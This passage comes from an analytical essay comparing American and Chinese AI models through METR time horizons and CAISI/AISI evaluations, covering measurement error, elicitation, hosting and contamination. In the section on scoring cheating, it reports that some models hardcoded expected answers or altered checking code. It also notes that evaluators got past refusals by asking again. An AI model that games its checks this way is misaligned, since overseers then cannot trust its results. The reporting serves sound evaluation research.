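But Chinese developers compete for programmers' business too. Kimi K3's lag was shortest on the Artificial Analysis index, which at the time gave more than half its weight to tests of agents and short coding problems. If Chinese companies have concentrated on coding even more than American ones, a software test would make China look closer to the United States than it is in other fields.

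The hacking results support this, at least for the longest tasks. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were further behind on the simulated network than on narrow tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved none of the most serious outcomes on ExploitBench. So METR's suite probably overstates the American lead in industrial strength and may understate the lead in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR could check this by calculating separate horizons for software, machine learning and cybersecurity and comparing the national gap in each, but it would first need to test more of the recent Chinese models.

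## How far the hours and the months can be trusted as quantities

Separate horizons for software and hacking would help little if the hours themselves were unreliable. Saying that American models have twice the horizon of Chinese ones treats the score as a quantity, like weight or temperature. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any score of AI ability should be treated this way. Lewis argues that we can call a new model a big leap or a small step only if we have a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI.

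### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

METR's equation assumes that each doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for models by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, which can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others but can never fall:

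log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂(t))

Each model has its own a, while b and f are the same for all. Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curve in two ways. The first puts f into METR's equation. The second is a full IRT model, in which every task has its own difficulty and f gives the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. It also lets tasks from the same family be harder or easier together.

The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes three minutes.

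The same multiple of human time can therefore represent very different gains in ability. Suppose model A completes 50% of three-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks, while model B completes 55% and 50%. B's horizon is ten times as long as A's, although B is only five points better at either length. Outside the flat stretch, with the slope from the earlier example of METR's method (b = 0.7), each doubling of length roughly halves the odds of success, so B would complete only about 9% of five-hour tasks. To increase B's horizon tenfold again, from 30 minutes to five hours, its developers would have to raise that 9% to 50%.

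A flexible curve can fit the data used to estimate it and still predict new data poorly, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on data left out of the fit. They split the 79 task families into five groups, predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four, and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both versions of their curve did better on all 12 than a baseline that already improved on METR's published method. However, this evidence comes from pooling the models, and for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

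Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's original 95% ranges. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models. The flat stretch therefore matters more for comparing earlier models than for comparing the current leaders.

The study also shows that METR's repeated runs add less information than independent runs would. If a model's runs on the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Because a model's second run at a task usually has the same result as its first, METR gains much more precision from adding a new task than from repeating an old one.

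Nguyen and Fithian tested two of their five questions about construct validity. One was whether human time predicts which tasks models fail. In METR's suite, it does so well overall but poorly between two and 30 minutes. The other was whether equal steps in the score mean equal steps in ability, and the flat stretch is a clear exception. They assumed the answers to the remaining three questions, which are more doubtful because METR's tasks are so clean and many of the long ones have only estimated times.

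### An ability score with hours as its label

The IRT version also gives each model an ability score that is not measured in hours. Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted these scores to fit the logarithms of METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The fit was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.996 out of a possible 1. The ability scores were visibly closer to METR's figures than the corrected time horizons were.

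This happens because METR fits a straight line, which can't follow the flat stretch. A model's position on the line depends on its results across the whole suite, where tasks range from a few seconds to a day, and the flat stretch covers only part of that range. The fit therefore estimates the model's general ability and converts it to hours as if difficulty rose evenly.

The figures METR published in June 2025 with its study of Chinese models show the same pattern. From GPT-4o to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon rose from nine minutes to 29, and the average score on the suite rose by 12 points. From that Claude model to o3, the horizon rose to 92 minutes, and the average score rose by 13 points. The horizon grew by a factor of about 3.2 both times, with nearly the same gain in average score, although the first increase lies inside the flat stretch and the second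 almost entirely outside it.

So a tenfold rise in METR's published figures represents roughly the same gain in ability wherever it occurs. The hours are less reliable when taken literally. A model with a published horizon of nine minutes may not have a 50% chance of completing nine-minute tasks.

This is mostly good for comparing countries, which depends more on measuring ability than on measuring hours. But it weakens the main practical argument for time horizons, which is that a minister can understand the unit. If the number is an ability score, it has much in common with Epoch's index, and the hours are a helpful label that is sometimes accurate and sometimes misleading. The steps are also even only in the IRT sense of equal changes in the odds of success on METR's tasks. Lewis's objection still applies to anyone who wants equal steps in usefulness or power.

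### Working out a lag from METR's figures

A backward-looking lag avoids much of this problem if we count it from the American models just above and below on the scale, because stretching or squeezing part of the scale doesn't change the models' order.

In June 2025, METR published a preliminary evaluation of four DeepSeek models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, and scored runs in which the model tried to cheat as zero. METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the best models of late 2024. Its data file gives release dates and horizons for these models and for American ones, which is enough to work out the lags.

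| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (range) | Months behind neighbouring American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 minutes (1 to 5) | 15 to 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 minutes (2 to 11) | 18 to 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes (9 to 35) | 3.4 to 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes (14 to 51) | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 minutes (11 to 42) | 5.0 to 6.3 |
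| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 minutes (13 to 64) | 5.7 to 7.2 |

The most capable of the six, DeepSeek-R1-0528, has a time horizon between those of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29 minutes) and OpenAI's December 2024 o1 (39 minutes). It was therefore six or seven months behind, while the earlier R1 had been three or four months behind. Between January and May, DeepSeek's best horizon rose by four minutes, while the best American one rose from 39 minutes to 92.

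The table also appears to show China's lag falling from at least 18 months in September 2024 to about five in December. DeepSeek's progress explains some of this sudden fall, but METR's choice of models may explain some too. METR evaluated models from only two companies, so the table would omit a better Chinese model released by another company that autumn.

The lag changes a great deal if we use the ends of R1-0528's range instead of the central estimate. The model would be 1.4 to 3.1 months behind at 64 minutes and 11 to 12.5 months behind at 13 minutes.

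The lag also depends on the success rate. R1-0528's 80% horizon is 3.8 minutes (range 1.1 to 11.5), which falls between those of American models from June and September 2024, a lag of 8.5 to 11 months. This could mean that R1-0528 was less reliable than American models with a similar 50% horizon. It could also be noise in the slope of its curve, which METR estimates separately for each model. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed METR's earlier finding that giving every model the same slope predicts results better. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two lags would be equal.

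Calculating the lag from the ratio of horizons gives less consistent results than matching dates. OpenAI's o3, the leader at the time, came out six weeks before R1-0528 and had a horizon three times as long, a difference of about 1.6 doublings. On METR's first suite, the doubling time was 109 days for models since 2024, 165 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for models since 2019. These rates give lags of 7, 10 and 11 months. Only the lag from the most recent rate agrees with the release dates, because the lag covers only recent progress.

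All of these figures take for granted that METR got as much out of DeepSeek's models as it did out of the American ones.

### Which errors cancel

The ranges in the table make a lag look more uncertain than it is. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and runs, so they show how much a horizon might change with a new set of tasks. But the American and Chinese models were tested on the same tasks, so a harder set would shorten both horizons and change the gap between them much less than either horizon.

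If e is the error in each model's horizon, measured in doublings, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors, then

error in the gap = e × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

For R1-0528 and its American neighbours, the error in a single horizon, e, is about 1.1 doublings either way. If the errors were independent (ρ = 0), the error in the gap would be about 1.6 doublings, or five and a half months at the 109-day rate. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be 0.7 doublings, or two and a half months. The error in the gap is smaller than e whenever the correlation is above one half. A correlation that high seems likely for models that mostly find the same tasks hard.

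The value of 0.8 is only an illustration. Anyone could calculate the actual value from METR's public data by drawing a random sample of tasks, working out both models' horizons from that sample, recording the gap, and repeating this a few thousand times. A published range for the gap would be far more useful to policymakers than separate ranges for each model.

The errors don't cancel completely, because a change of tasks can help one model more than another. METR's move to version 1.1 of its suite in January 2026 shows how much. METR re-estimated 14 models, including these:

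| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the first suite and 1.5 times as long on the new one. At a doubling time of 131 days, this difference takes about two months off Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, although neither model changed. A lead of one country over another could shift just as easily. METR attributes the changes in the estimates mostly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and says the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

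Errors in the human times can cancel too. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would lengthen or shorten horizons by a factor of 2.3. But if METR's contractors were equally slow on every task, every model's horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the ratio between two countries' horizons would stay the same.

It would be a more serious problem if the better contractors tended to take the harder tasks. That would shorten the recorded times for long tasks, which would mainly shorten the leader's horizon. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

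### The top of the scale

When a model completes nearly every task in the suite, there are too few failures to establish an upper limit on its time horizon, and the range around the estimate widens.

By METR's count, only five of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take a person 16 hours or more. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the longest take about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit in February 2026. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published on Planned Obsolescence, METR's Ajeya Cotra counts 19 software tasks expected to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once and four of them reliably.

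So few tasks are left to separate the best models that a single task can greatly change an estimate. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. At a doubling time of 131 days, that could shorten an estimated American lead by nearly four months or lengthen it by two.

A few tasks could greatly change a model's measured horizon even before models reached the ceiling. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the pseudonymous writer shash42 noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks of between one and two hours, yet had a horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks of between two and four hours, most of them hacking challenges, and this pulled the whole curve down. A handful of such tasks could therefore greatly shorten the measured horizon of a country whose models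 were weak at hacking.

Choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a standard way to limit extreme values when fitting a curve, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. According to METR (2026), the correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. It therefore narrowed the gap between strong and weak models by up to a third of a doubling, or about six weeks.

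Mythos Preview was the last model METR added before it warned about measurements above 16 hours. METR gave it a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, which spans almost a year of progress at the 131-day doubling time. Mythos Preview was clearly well ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking, which had a horizon of 54 minutes, but its horizon could be anywhere from nine to 60 times as long.

The ceiling is much less of a problem for a backward-looking lag. To calculate the lag, METR needs to measure only the Chinese model and the American models it has just overtaken, not the current leader. If a Chinese model had a horizon of three and a half hours, for example, it would match GPT-5, and the lag would be the time since GPT-5's release in August 2025. METR could have used its existing tasks to calculate the lag for any Chinese model with a horizon comfortably below 16 hours. Calculating the ratio between the leaders'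 horizons, or forecasting when China will catch up, does require longer tasks.

Lee reports that METR pays its contractors at least $50 an hour, so the usual four attempts at a 160-hour task would cost at least $32,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

Adding more long tasks makes the estimates more precise. After METR added some in version 1.1, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Within weeks, however, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated too.

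Task length may also be less meaningful for very long tasks. foxphilip's point about breaking up problems longer than a year could apply to much shorter ones. Cotra suggests that a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects by giving the parts to copies of itself, but doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

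If Cotra's reasoning is even partly right, Nguyen and Fithian's curve could have a second flat stretch somewhere beyond 80 hours. They see no reason to expect newly written, longer tasks to continue the straight line. If one country's models reached such a stretch first, their horizon would jump from weeks to months or years with only a small gain in ability, and a chart of horizons would show a runaway lead even though the lead in ability scores was modest. METR staff have discussed measuring tasks by the time a large team would need instead of one person's time, which would remove some of this effect.

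### What METR has measured since

METR's data file still used version 1.1 on October 6, 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The longer tasks arrived only with the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, whose title describes AI abilities as "getting harder to measure". Its appendix includes diagnostics for the time horizon, the kind of check that Nguyen and Fithian had recommended for any suite with longer tasks. Faisal lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that reached a time horizon of a work week, and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

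The update also describes work for which hours are a poor guide to difficulty. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing one test might take a researcher less than a week, so a model with a week-long horizon would be expected to succeed more often than not, but that horizon applies only to tasks with checkable answers.

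The lack of Chinese models on METR's list is a bigger obstacle to comparing countries than the lack of long tasks. In August 2026, the newest Chinese model on the list was still Kimi K2 Thinking, with a time horizon of 54 minutes. The American frontier had passed that in February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anyone who took Kimi K2 Thinking for China's best model in November 2026 would have concluded that China was 21 months behind. CAISI, the UK's AISI and Epoch tested newer Chinese models and mostly found lags of four to eight months.

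### A steady lag and a widening gap

Even with perfect measurements, hours and months can tell different stories. Rearranging the formula for the backward-looking lag gives

leader's horizon / follower's horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

When a follower is seven months behind, the leader's task horizon is 2 times the follower's if horizons double every seven months, 3.1 times if they double every 4.3 months (131 days), and 3.8 times if they double every 3.6 months. So if doubling speeds up, a follower can stay seven months behind and still fall further behind in the length of tasks its models can do.

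Suppose the leader's horizon doubles every seven months until it reaches two hours, and every 4.3 months after that. The follower is always seven months behind.

| Months since the change | Leader | Follower | Lag | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 7 months | 2.0 | 1 hour |
| 7 | 6.2 hours | 2 hours | 7 months | 3.1 | 4.2 hours |
| 14 | 19.1 hours | 6.2 hours | 7 months | 3.1 | 12.9 hours |

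This table supports three accurate descriptions of the leader's advantage. It is stable if measured by the lag, which never changes. It grew by half in the first seven months and then stopped growing if measured by the ratio, which went from 2 to 3.1. It grew the whole time if measured by the difference in hours, which went from one to nearly 13.

The first seven months after the leader speeds up are especially easy to misread. A follower with a constant seven-month lag is still repeating the leader's slower progress from before the change, so it appears to be failing to keep up even though its lag in months is the same.

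Conversely, if the follower sped up at once and held the ratio at 2, its lag would shrink from seven months to 4.3. Journalists would report that it was catching up, although its models could still do tasks only half as long as the leader's.

The difference in hours is the least useful of the three figures because it grows whenever both countries improve at the same percentage rate. The ratio is a better measure of how much more the leader's models can do today, provided that both horizons are within the range METR can measure. The lag is a better measure of how long only the leader has a new ability.

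The choice of doubling time also changes what a policy target means. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. If horizons doubled every seven months, that lead would require American models to have horizons three to 11 times as long as Chinese ones. At 4.3 months per doubling, they would have to be seven to 48 times as long, and at the 3.6 months reported in November, 10 to 100 times.

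## Whether American and Chinese models are tested on equal terms

All these lags and ratios assume that evaluators got as much out of the Chinese models as out of the American ones. A model on its own only produces text, so before it can repair a program or attack a network, evaluators have to give it tools, write its instructions, set limits and find computers to run it on. Each of these choices can raise or lower its score. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform at its best. If they do this better for one country's models, part of the gap they measure comes from their own work.

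### What goes into a score besides the model

The scaffold determines which tools a model has and what information it receives after each step. In ReAct, a simple and common design, the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. METR also uses its own scaffold, Triframe, and sometimes Claude Code or Codex, the programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models.

Even a prompt without hints can affect a model's score, because an answer in the wrong format can be marked wrong. The token budget limits how much a model can read and write before the evaluator stops the run. Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. In its June 2025 tests, METR set the temperature to 0 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.7 for Alibaba's Qwen models.

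The company that hosts a model can also affect its score, by storing the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory or by mishandling its tool calls.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score cheating. In the June 2025 tests, some models wrote the expected answers into their programs or altered the code that checked them, and METR scored those runs as zero. This made little difference, because even DeepSeek-R1-0528, which cheated most often, did so in only 15 of 1,048 runs. Counting those runs as successes would have raised its success rate by 1.4 percentage points.

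### One working day per model

METR's set-up varies between models because it uses the practice tasks to pick a scaffold that suits each one. After the main runs, it checks whether the model had enough tokens. For an open-weight model, the outside host has to run the model correctly and reliably and store no data.

How well elicitation draws out a model's abilities depends on how much time staff spend on it. METR spent about one working day on elicitation for each of the six DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than for some earlier models. It ran all six with a lightly modified version of the Triframe scaffold and warned that a different scaffold might get much better results from them. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies.

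The two R1 models had a budget of eight million tokens per run, and the other four models had two million. METR expected that only Qwen2.5-72B would have done substantially better with a larger budget, but METR's connection to that model was too unreliable to allow one. Some of Qwen2.5-72B's lag of at least 18 months may therefore be due to hosting.

The American models in the comparison had different set-ups. METR's data file shows that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran on an older scaffold called "modular". It labels OpenAI's o1 "elicited", which suggests that someone did extra work on it. R1-0528 falls between these two models, so its lag of six or seven months comes from comparing three models with three set-ups.

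A modest improvement in R1-0528's set-up would have shortened that lag a lot. If its 31-minute time horizon had been 26% longer, the model would have passed o1 and lagged by three to six months. If it had been 74% longer, the model would have passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and lagged by at most three months. Nobody knows whether another week of work on the set-up would have lengthened the time horizon by 74% or not at all.

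### Kimi K2 Thinking and its host

METR ran Kimi K2 Thinking through an outside hosting company, Novita AI, rather than Moonshot AI's own service. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes Kimi K2's performance as inconsistent across hosts, especially when the model calls tools. It cites a test by Andon Labs that found much better tool use on the official service. Moonshot AI sells that service, so it has a reason to criticize its competitors, but anyone can run its open-source tool for checking hosts.

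Faulty tool calls would do the most damage on long tasks. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* says the model can make 200 to 300 calls in a row. Suppose a host garbles one call in 200, and each garbled call ruins the run. A 20-call task would avoid a garbled call 90% of the time, but a 200-call task only 37% of the time. Models can often repeat a failed call, so the loss would be smaller in practice. Still, a host that handles short questions well could noticeably shorten a model's measured time horizon.

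The only figure for how much outside hosting lowers performance is second-hand. According to an automated profile of Moonshot published by QuickNode, the company warned in November 2025 of drops of more than 20 percentage points on outside hosts. If poor hosting had lowered Kimi K2 Thinking's success rate on METR's tasks by 20 points, its true chance of completing a 54-minute task would be 70% instead of 50%. With the slope from the earlier example of METR's method (b = 0.7), its horizon would be about two hours, and it would have been three or four months behind the American frontier instead of eight to 11.

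That is a bad case, and there is no evidence that Novita was a faulty host. METR looks for hosts that run models correctly, so the actual loss may have been close to zero. But METR's published range for the model doesn't cover this kind of error, because a faulty host would affect every sample of tasks and runs.

Kimi K2 Thinking's 54-minute horizon comes from the first version of METR's task suite, while the horizons of American models released in 2026 come from version 1.1. *louismegatron's Shortform* points out that version 1.1 has no results for any Chinese model. The change of suite moved some models' horizons a lot, so it could account for part of any gap between Kimi and those newer models.

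### One scaffold for everybody

CAISI avoids the hosting problem by downloading open-weight models and running them on cloud servers it controls. It uses the developer's recommended settings, including maximum thinking. For GLM-5.2, CAISI ran a version that stores parameters in eight bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers.

CAISI then checks its work by trying to reproduce the developer's published scores. Its scores matched for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and a maths competition. This is good evidence that both models were running properly.

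However, these tests only involve answering questions, so they can't show whether a scaffold suits a model. For most tasks that involve tools, CAISI gives every model the same ReAct scaffold. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because its prompts, scaffolds and token budgets differ from theirs.

Moonshot reported 71.3% for Kimi K2 Thinking on those repairs, while CAISI measured 56.2% for Kimi and 63% for GPT-5. Comparing Moonshot's figure for Kimi with CAISI's figure for GPT-5 would put the Chinese model eight points ahead, but in CAISI's common set-up it was seven points behind. The 15-point drop in Kimi's score doesn't prove that the set-up was unfair to it, because the same scaffold and budget probably lowered GPT-5's score too.

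CAISI's token budgets use a weighted count:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input counts each piece of text once. Total input counts it again every time the model rereads it, which an agent does at nearly every step. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 tokens of new text, and rereading brings its total input to 20 million. Its weighted count is 200,000 for output, plus 92,000 for unique input and 400,000 for total input, or 692,000. That is within CAISI's limit of one million for hacking challenges and for PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another language, but over its limit of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified.

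An equal token budget disadvantages models that reason at length, as some Chinese models do. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking used more tokens than any other model on its index, and thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, describes the later model as slow and apparently a heavy user of tokens. If such a model runs out of tokens on a task it would otherwise have finished, the score reflects its efficiency as well as its ability. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome, CAISI instead limits models to 300 messages, which is less of a disadvantage for a model that reasons at length between actions.

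### What a prompt was worth

CAISI ran GLM-5.2's maths tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI's maths scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are the same as in its May report, published before GLM-5.2 came out, so it probably didn't rerun those models with Z.ai's prompt. If so, the difference in prompts favored GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

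We can roughly estimate how much the effect adds to the lag. In May, GPT-5.5's average score across CAISI's five domains was 20 points higher than V4 Pro's, and V4 Pro was about eight months behind, so American models gained about 2.5 points a month. Mathematics is one of the five domains, so losing 5 to 10 points there would lower the average by one to two points and add between two weeks and a little over three to the lag. If we exclude abstract reasoning, as the July table does, the range is about two and a half to five weeks.

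Repeating a test can also change a score. In its July 8 report, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% (±0.9 points) on ExploitBench. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI scored it at 24%. Kimi K3 scored 32% in the later report, so the change in GLM-5.2's score was about a third of the gap between the two models.

### Safeguards on or off

American models get another kind of special treatment in CAISI's tests of ability, which used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that the public can't get. These versions lacked system-level safeguards, the separate programs companies often use to watch a model's requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

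Testing the American models with their safeguards off made the comparison more equal. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own servers without such filters, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 that way. With the filters on, an American model might have scored badly at hacking because its developer had blocked the work, even if the model had the skill.

CAISI left model-level safeguards, the refusals that developers train into a model, in place in both countries' models. This could make the Chinese scores understate what those models can do, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, and CAISI didn't test any models with them removed. In practice, the refusals had little effect. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-development tasks, and when V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI overcame the refusal by asking again.

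Whether to test models with their safeguards off depends on whose abilities we are comparing. An American company can use its own model without safeguards, and its government may be able to as well, so a comparison between states should test the models that way. Criminals have only the public version, with its safeguards on, so the most dangerous model available to them could still be an open-weight one that is several months behind in skill, because users can remove its safeguards.

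### Help from the developers

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given the evaluator METR access to models and free tokens. The list of companies METR has partnered with includes no Chinese developer.

On November 19, 2025, METR published time horizons for both OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out that day, and METR had evaluated it before release as part of a larger assessment of the model's risks. Kimi K2 Thinking had come out only 13 days earlier. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so it can't have had much time left to find out what suited Kimi.

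Chinese developers publish some help for evaluators. Moonshot AI has a guide to testing its models, with recommended settings, and Z.ai's maths prompt was useful to CAISI. Open weights also let evaluators run a model for as long as they like, and nobody can change it during a test. But published advice is less useful than talking to the developer's engineers when a model fails for no obvious reason.

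### The same set-up or the best one

Testing all models in the same way seems obviously fair, but it answers a narrower question than people usually ask. Suppose that an evaluator tests one American and one Chinese model with several scaffolds and gets these results:

| Set-up | American model | Chinese model | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same basic scaffold for both | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
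| The American model's best scaffold for both | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| The best scaffold found for each | 66% | 62% | 4 points |

The first two rows both use the same set-up for each model, but the leads differ. A company can use these rows to see what would happen if it swapped one model for the other and changed nothing else. The last row is closer to what each country could do with its model if it tried.

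A claim about strategic capability needs a comparison that tests each model with a scaffold built for it. A military hacking unit or an AI laboratory could spend months building a scaffold around the model it has, and it wouldn't care whether that scaffold also worked with a foreign rival's model.

Evaluators cannot know when they have found the best set-up for a model. An evaluator who spent a month on one country's model and a day on the other's could produce a large gap in measured performance, even in good faith. Using the same scaffold for both models prevents this uneven effort, though the scaffold may suit one model better.

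Putting equal effort into testing each model would be a workable compromise. Evaluators could spend the same number of days on each model, try the same range of scaffolds, ask each developer for advice, and raise the token budget until more tokens stopped helping. METR does most of this, but it spent less time on the DeepSeek and Qwen models than on some American ones. CAISI treats models more evenly but tries only one basic scaffold.

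### Equal tokens or equal money

An equal budget can mean equal tokens or equal money, and these differ because tokens cost far more on some models than on others. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI spent an average of $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the same money, V4 Pro could have tried each task about 45 times.

louismegatron used METR's data to argue that Chinese models can reach the time horizons of the best American ones simply by running twice, and still cost less. If runs were independent, a second one would raise a 50% chance of success to 75%. But GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near the length of its time horizon. If its chance on those was 50%, a second run would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 58%.

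Giving models equal money to spend helps the Chinese ones, but probably by much less than louismegatron suggests. It is a fair way to compare what countries can afford to do at scale. Giving models equal tokens, or a budget so large that none runs out, is better for comparing what they can do regardless of cost.

### How many months this could explain

Better elicitation would usually help American models too, so only the difference in gains affects the lag. For time horizons,

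reduction in lag = doubling time × log₂(Chinese gain / American gain)

where each gain is the factor by which a better set-up lengthens the time horizon. If better scaffolds doubled a Chinese model's horizon and made the American models' horizons 1.6 times as long, the ratio of gains would be 1.25. At a doubling time of 131 days, the lag would shrink by six weeks.

| Chinese gain divided by American gain | Reduction in lag |
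|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18 days |
| 1.25 | 42 days |
| 1.5 | 77 days |
| 2 | 131 days |

An error from neglecting one country's models doesn't cancel in a comparison, so it matters even if it seems small beside the other errors in time horizons. A table in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that the choice of tasks alone can often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, but much of that error cancels when models are compared.

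People disagree about whether American or Chinese models are underestimated more when evaluators don't try to get the best performance from them. AISI thinks its own set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. scaling01 thinks the American lead is larger than benchmarks in general suggest, and one reason given is that most evaluators don't spend the money and time needed to get the most from a model. AISI's judgment about its own tests deserves more weight because it knows its set-up, but it doesn't say how much special effort would have improved the American models.

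AISI also came closest to directly testing how the token budget affects the lag. On its narrow hacking tasks, it normally allows five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. When it allowed 50 million tokens per task, four times the usual total, and used 96 tasks instead of 70, each Chinese model still matched the same American models, so the lags stayed at four and five months. This suggests that the token budget doesn't affect the lag much, although matching each model to the nearest American one would miss a small change, and AISI didn't report trying different scaffolds.

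The scaffold could matter more. Moonshot's and CAISI's scores for Kimi K2 Thinking on software repairs differ by a factor of nearly two in the odds of success. On METR's curve with slope b = 0.7, the same change in odds would nearly double a model's time horizon. That would shorten the lag by four months if the American models gained nothing.

CAISI's estimate of the overall lag depends less on the scaffold, because many of its tests don't use one. If a better scaffold had raised V4 Pro's scores by 15 points on the hacking challenges and on both software tests, without raising any American model's scores, V4 Pro's average would have risen by six points. That would have cut its lag by about two and a half months, leaving it more than five months behind.

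## Whether models have already seen the tests or were trained towards them

Weak elicitation can make a Chinese model look worse than it is, while preparation for a test can inflate its score, which would make the measured lag too short. A model can gain points this way through contamination, training aimed at the test, or distillation.

Contamination means the test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train on text and code from the internet, where people post many tests. A model that has memorized an answer can give it without being able to solve a similar problem.

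Developers can also train a model on practice tasks that closely resemble the test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls this an easy way to raise scores on public tests. The model gets better at that kind of task but improves less at the wider work the test is meant to represent.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The new model may gain real skills, but only in the subjects those outputs covered. If the outputs were mostly about programming and general knowledge, tests of those subjects will overstate the new model's overall ability.

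Evaluators can detect contamination by testing a model on new questions of the same kind, which it can't have memorised. A model with a real but narrow skill will also do well on the new questions, so evaluators need a different kind of task to show that the skill is narrow.

### When memorised questions bias a comparison

Contamination is a case of differential item functioning in which the two groups are models that have seen a question and models that haven't. The Rasch model then needs an extra term, as it did for nationality:

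log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty + shift × S

S is 1 if the model has seen the question and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose a Chinese model and an American model are equally able, and each has a 50% chance of answering any unseen question correctly. If having seen a question raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 2, that chance rises to 88%. If the Chinese model has seen 30% of the questions and the American model 20%, they will score about 61.4% and 57.6%. These scores are 11.4 and 7.6 points too high, but the gap between them is off by only 3.8 points. If both models had seen the same share of the questions, the gap would be correct.

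To find out how often this happens, Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 models' results on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test itself gave a model a 19-point advantage on the original wording, while training on legitimate practice material gave it none.

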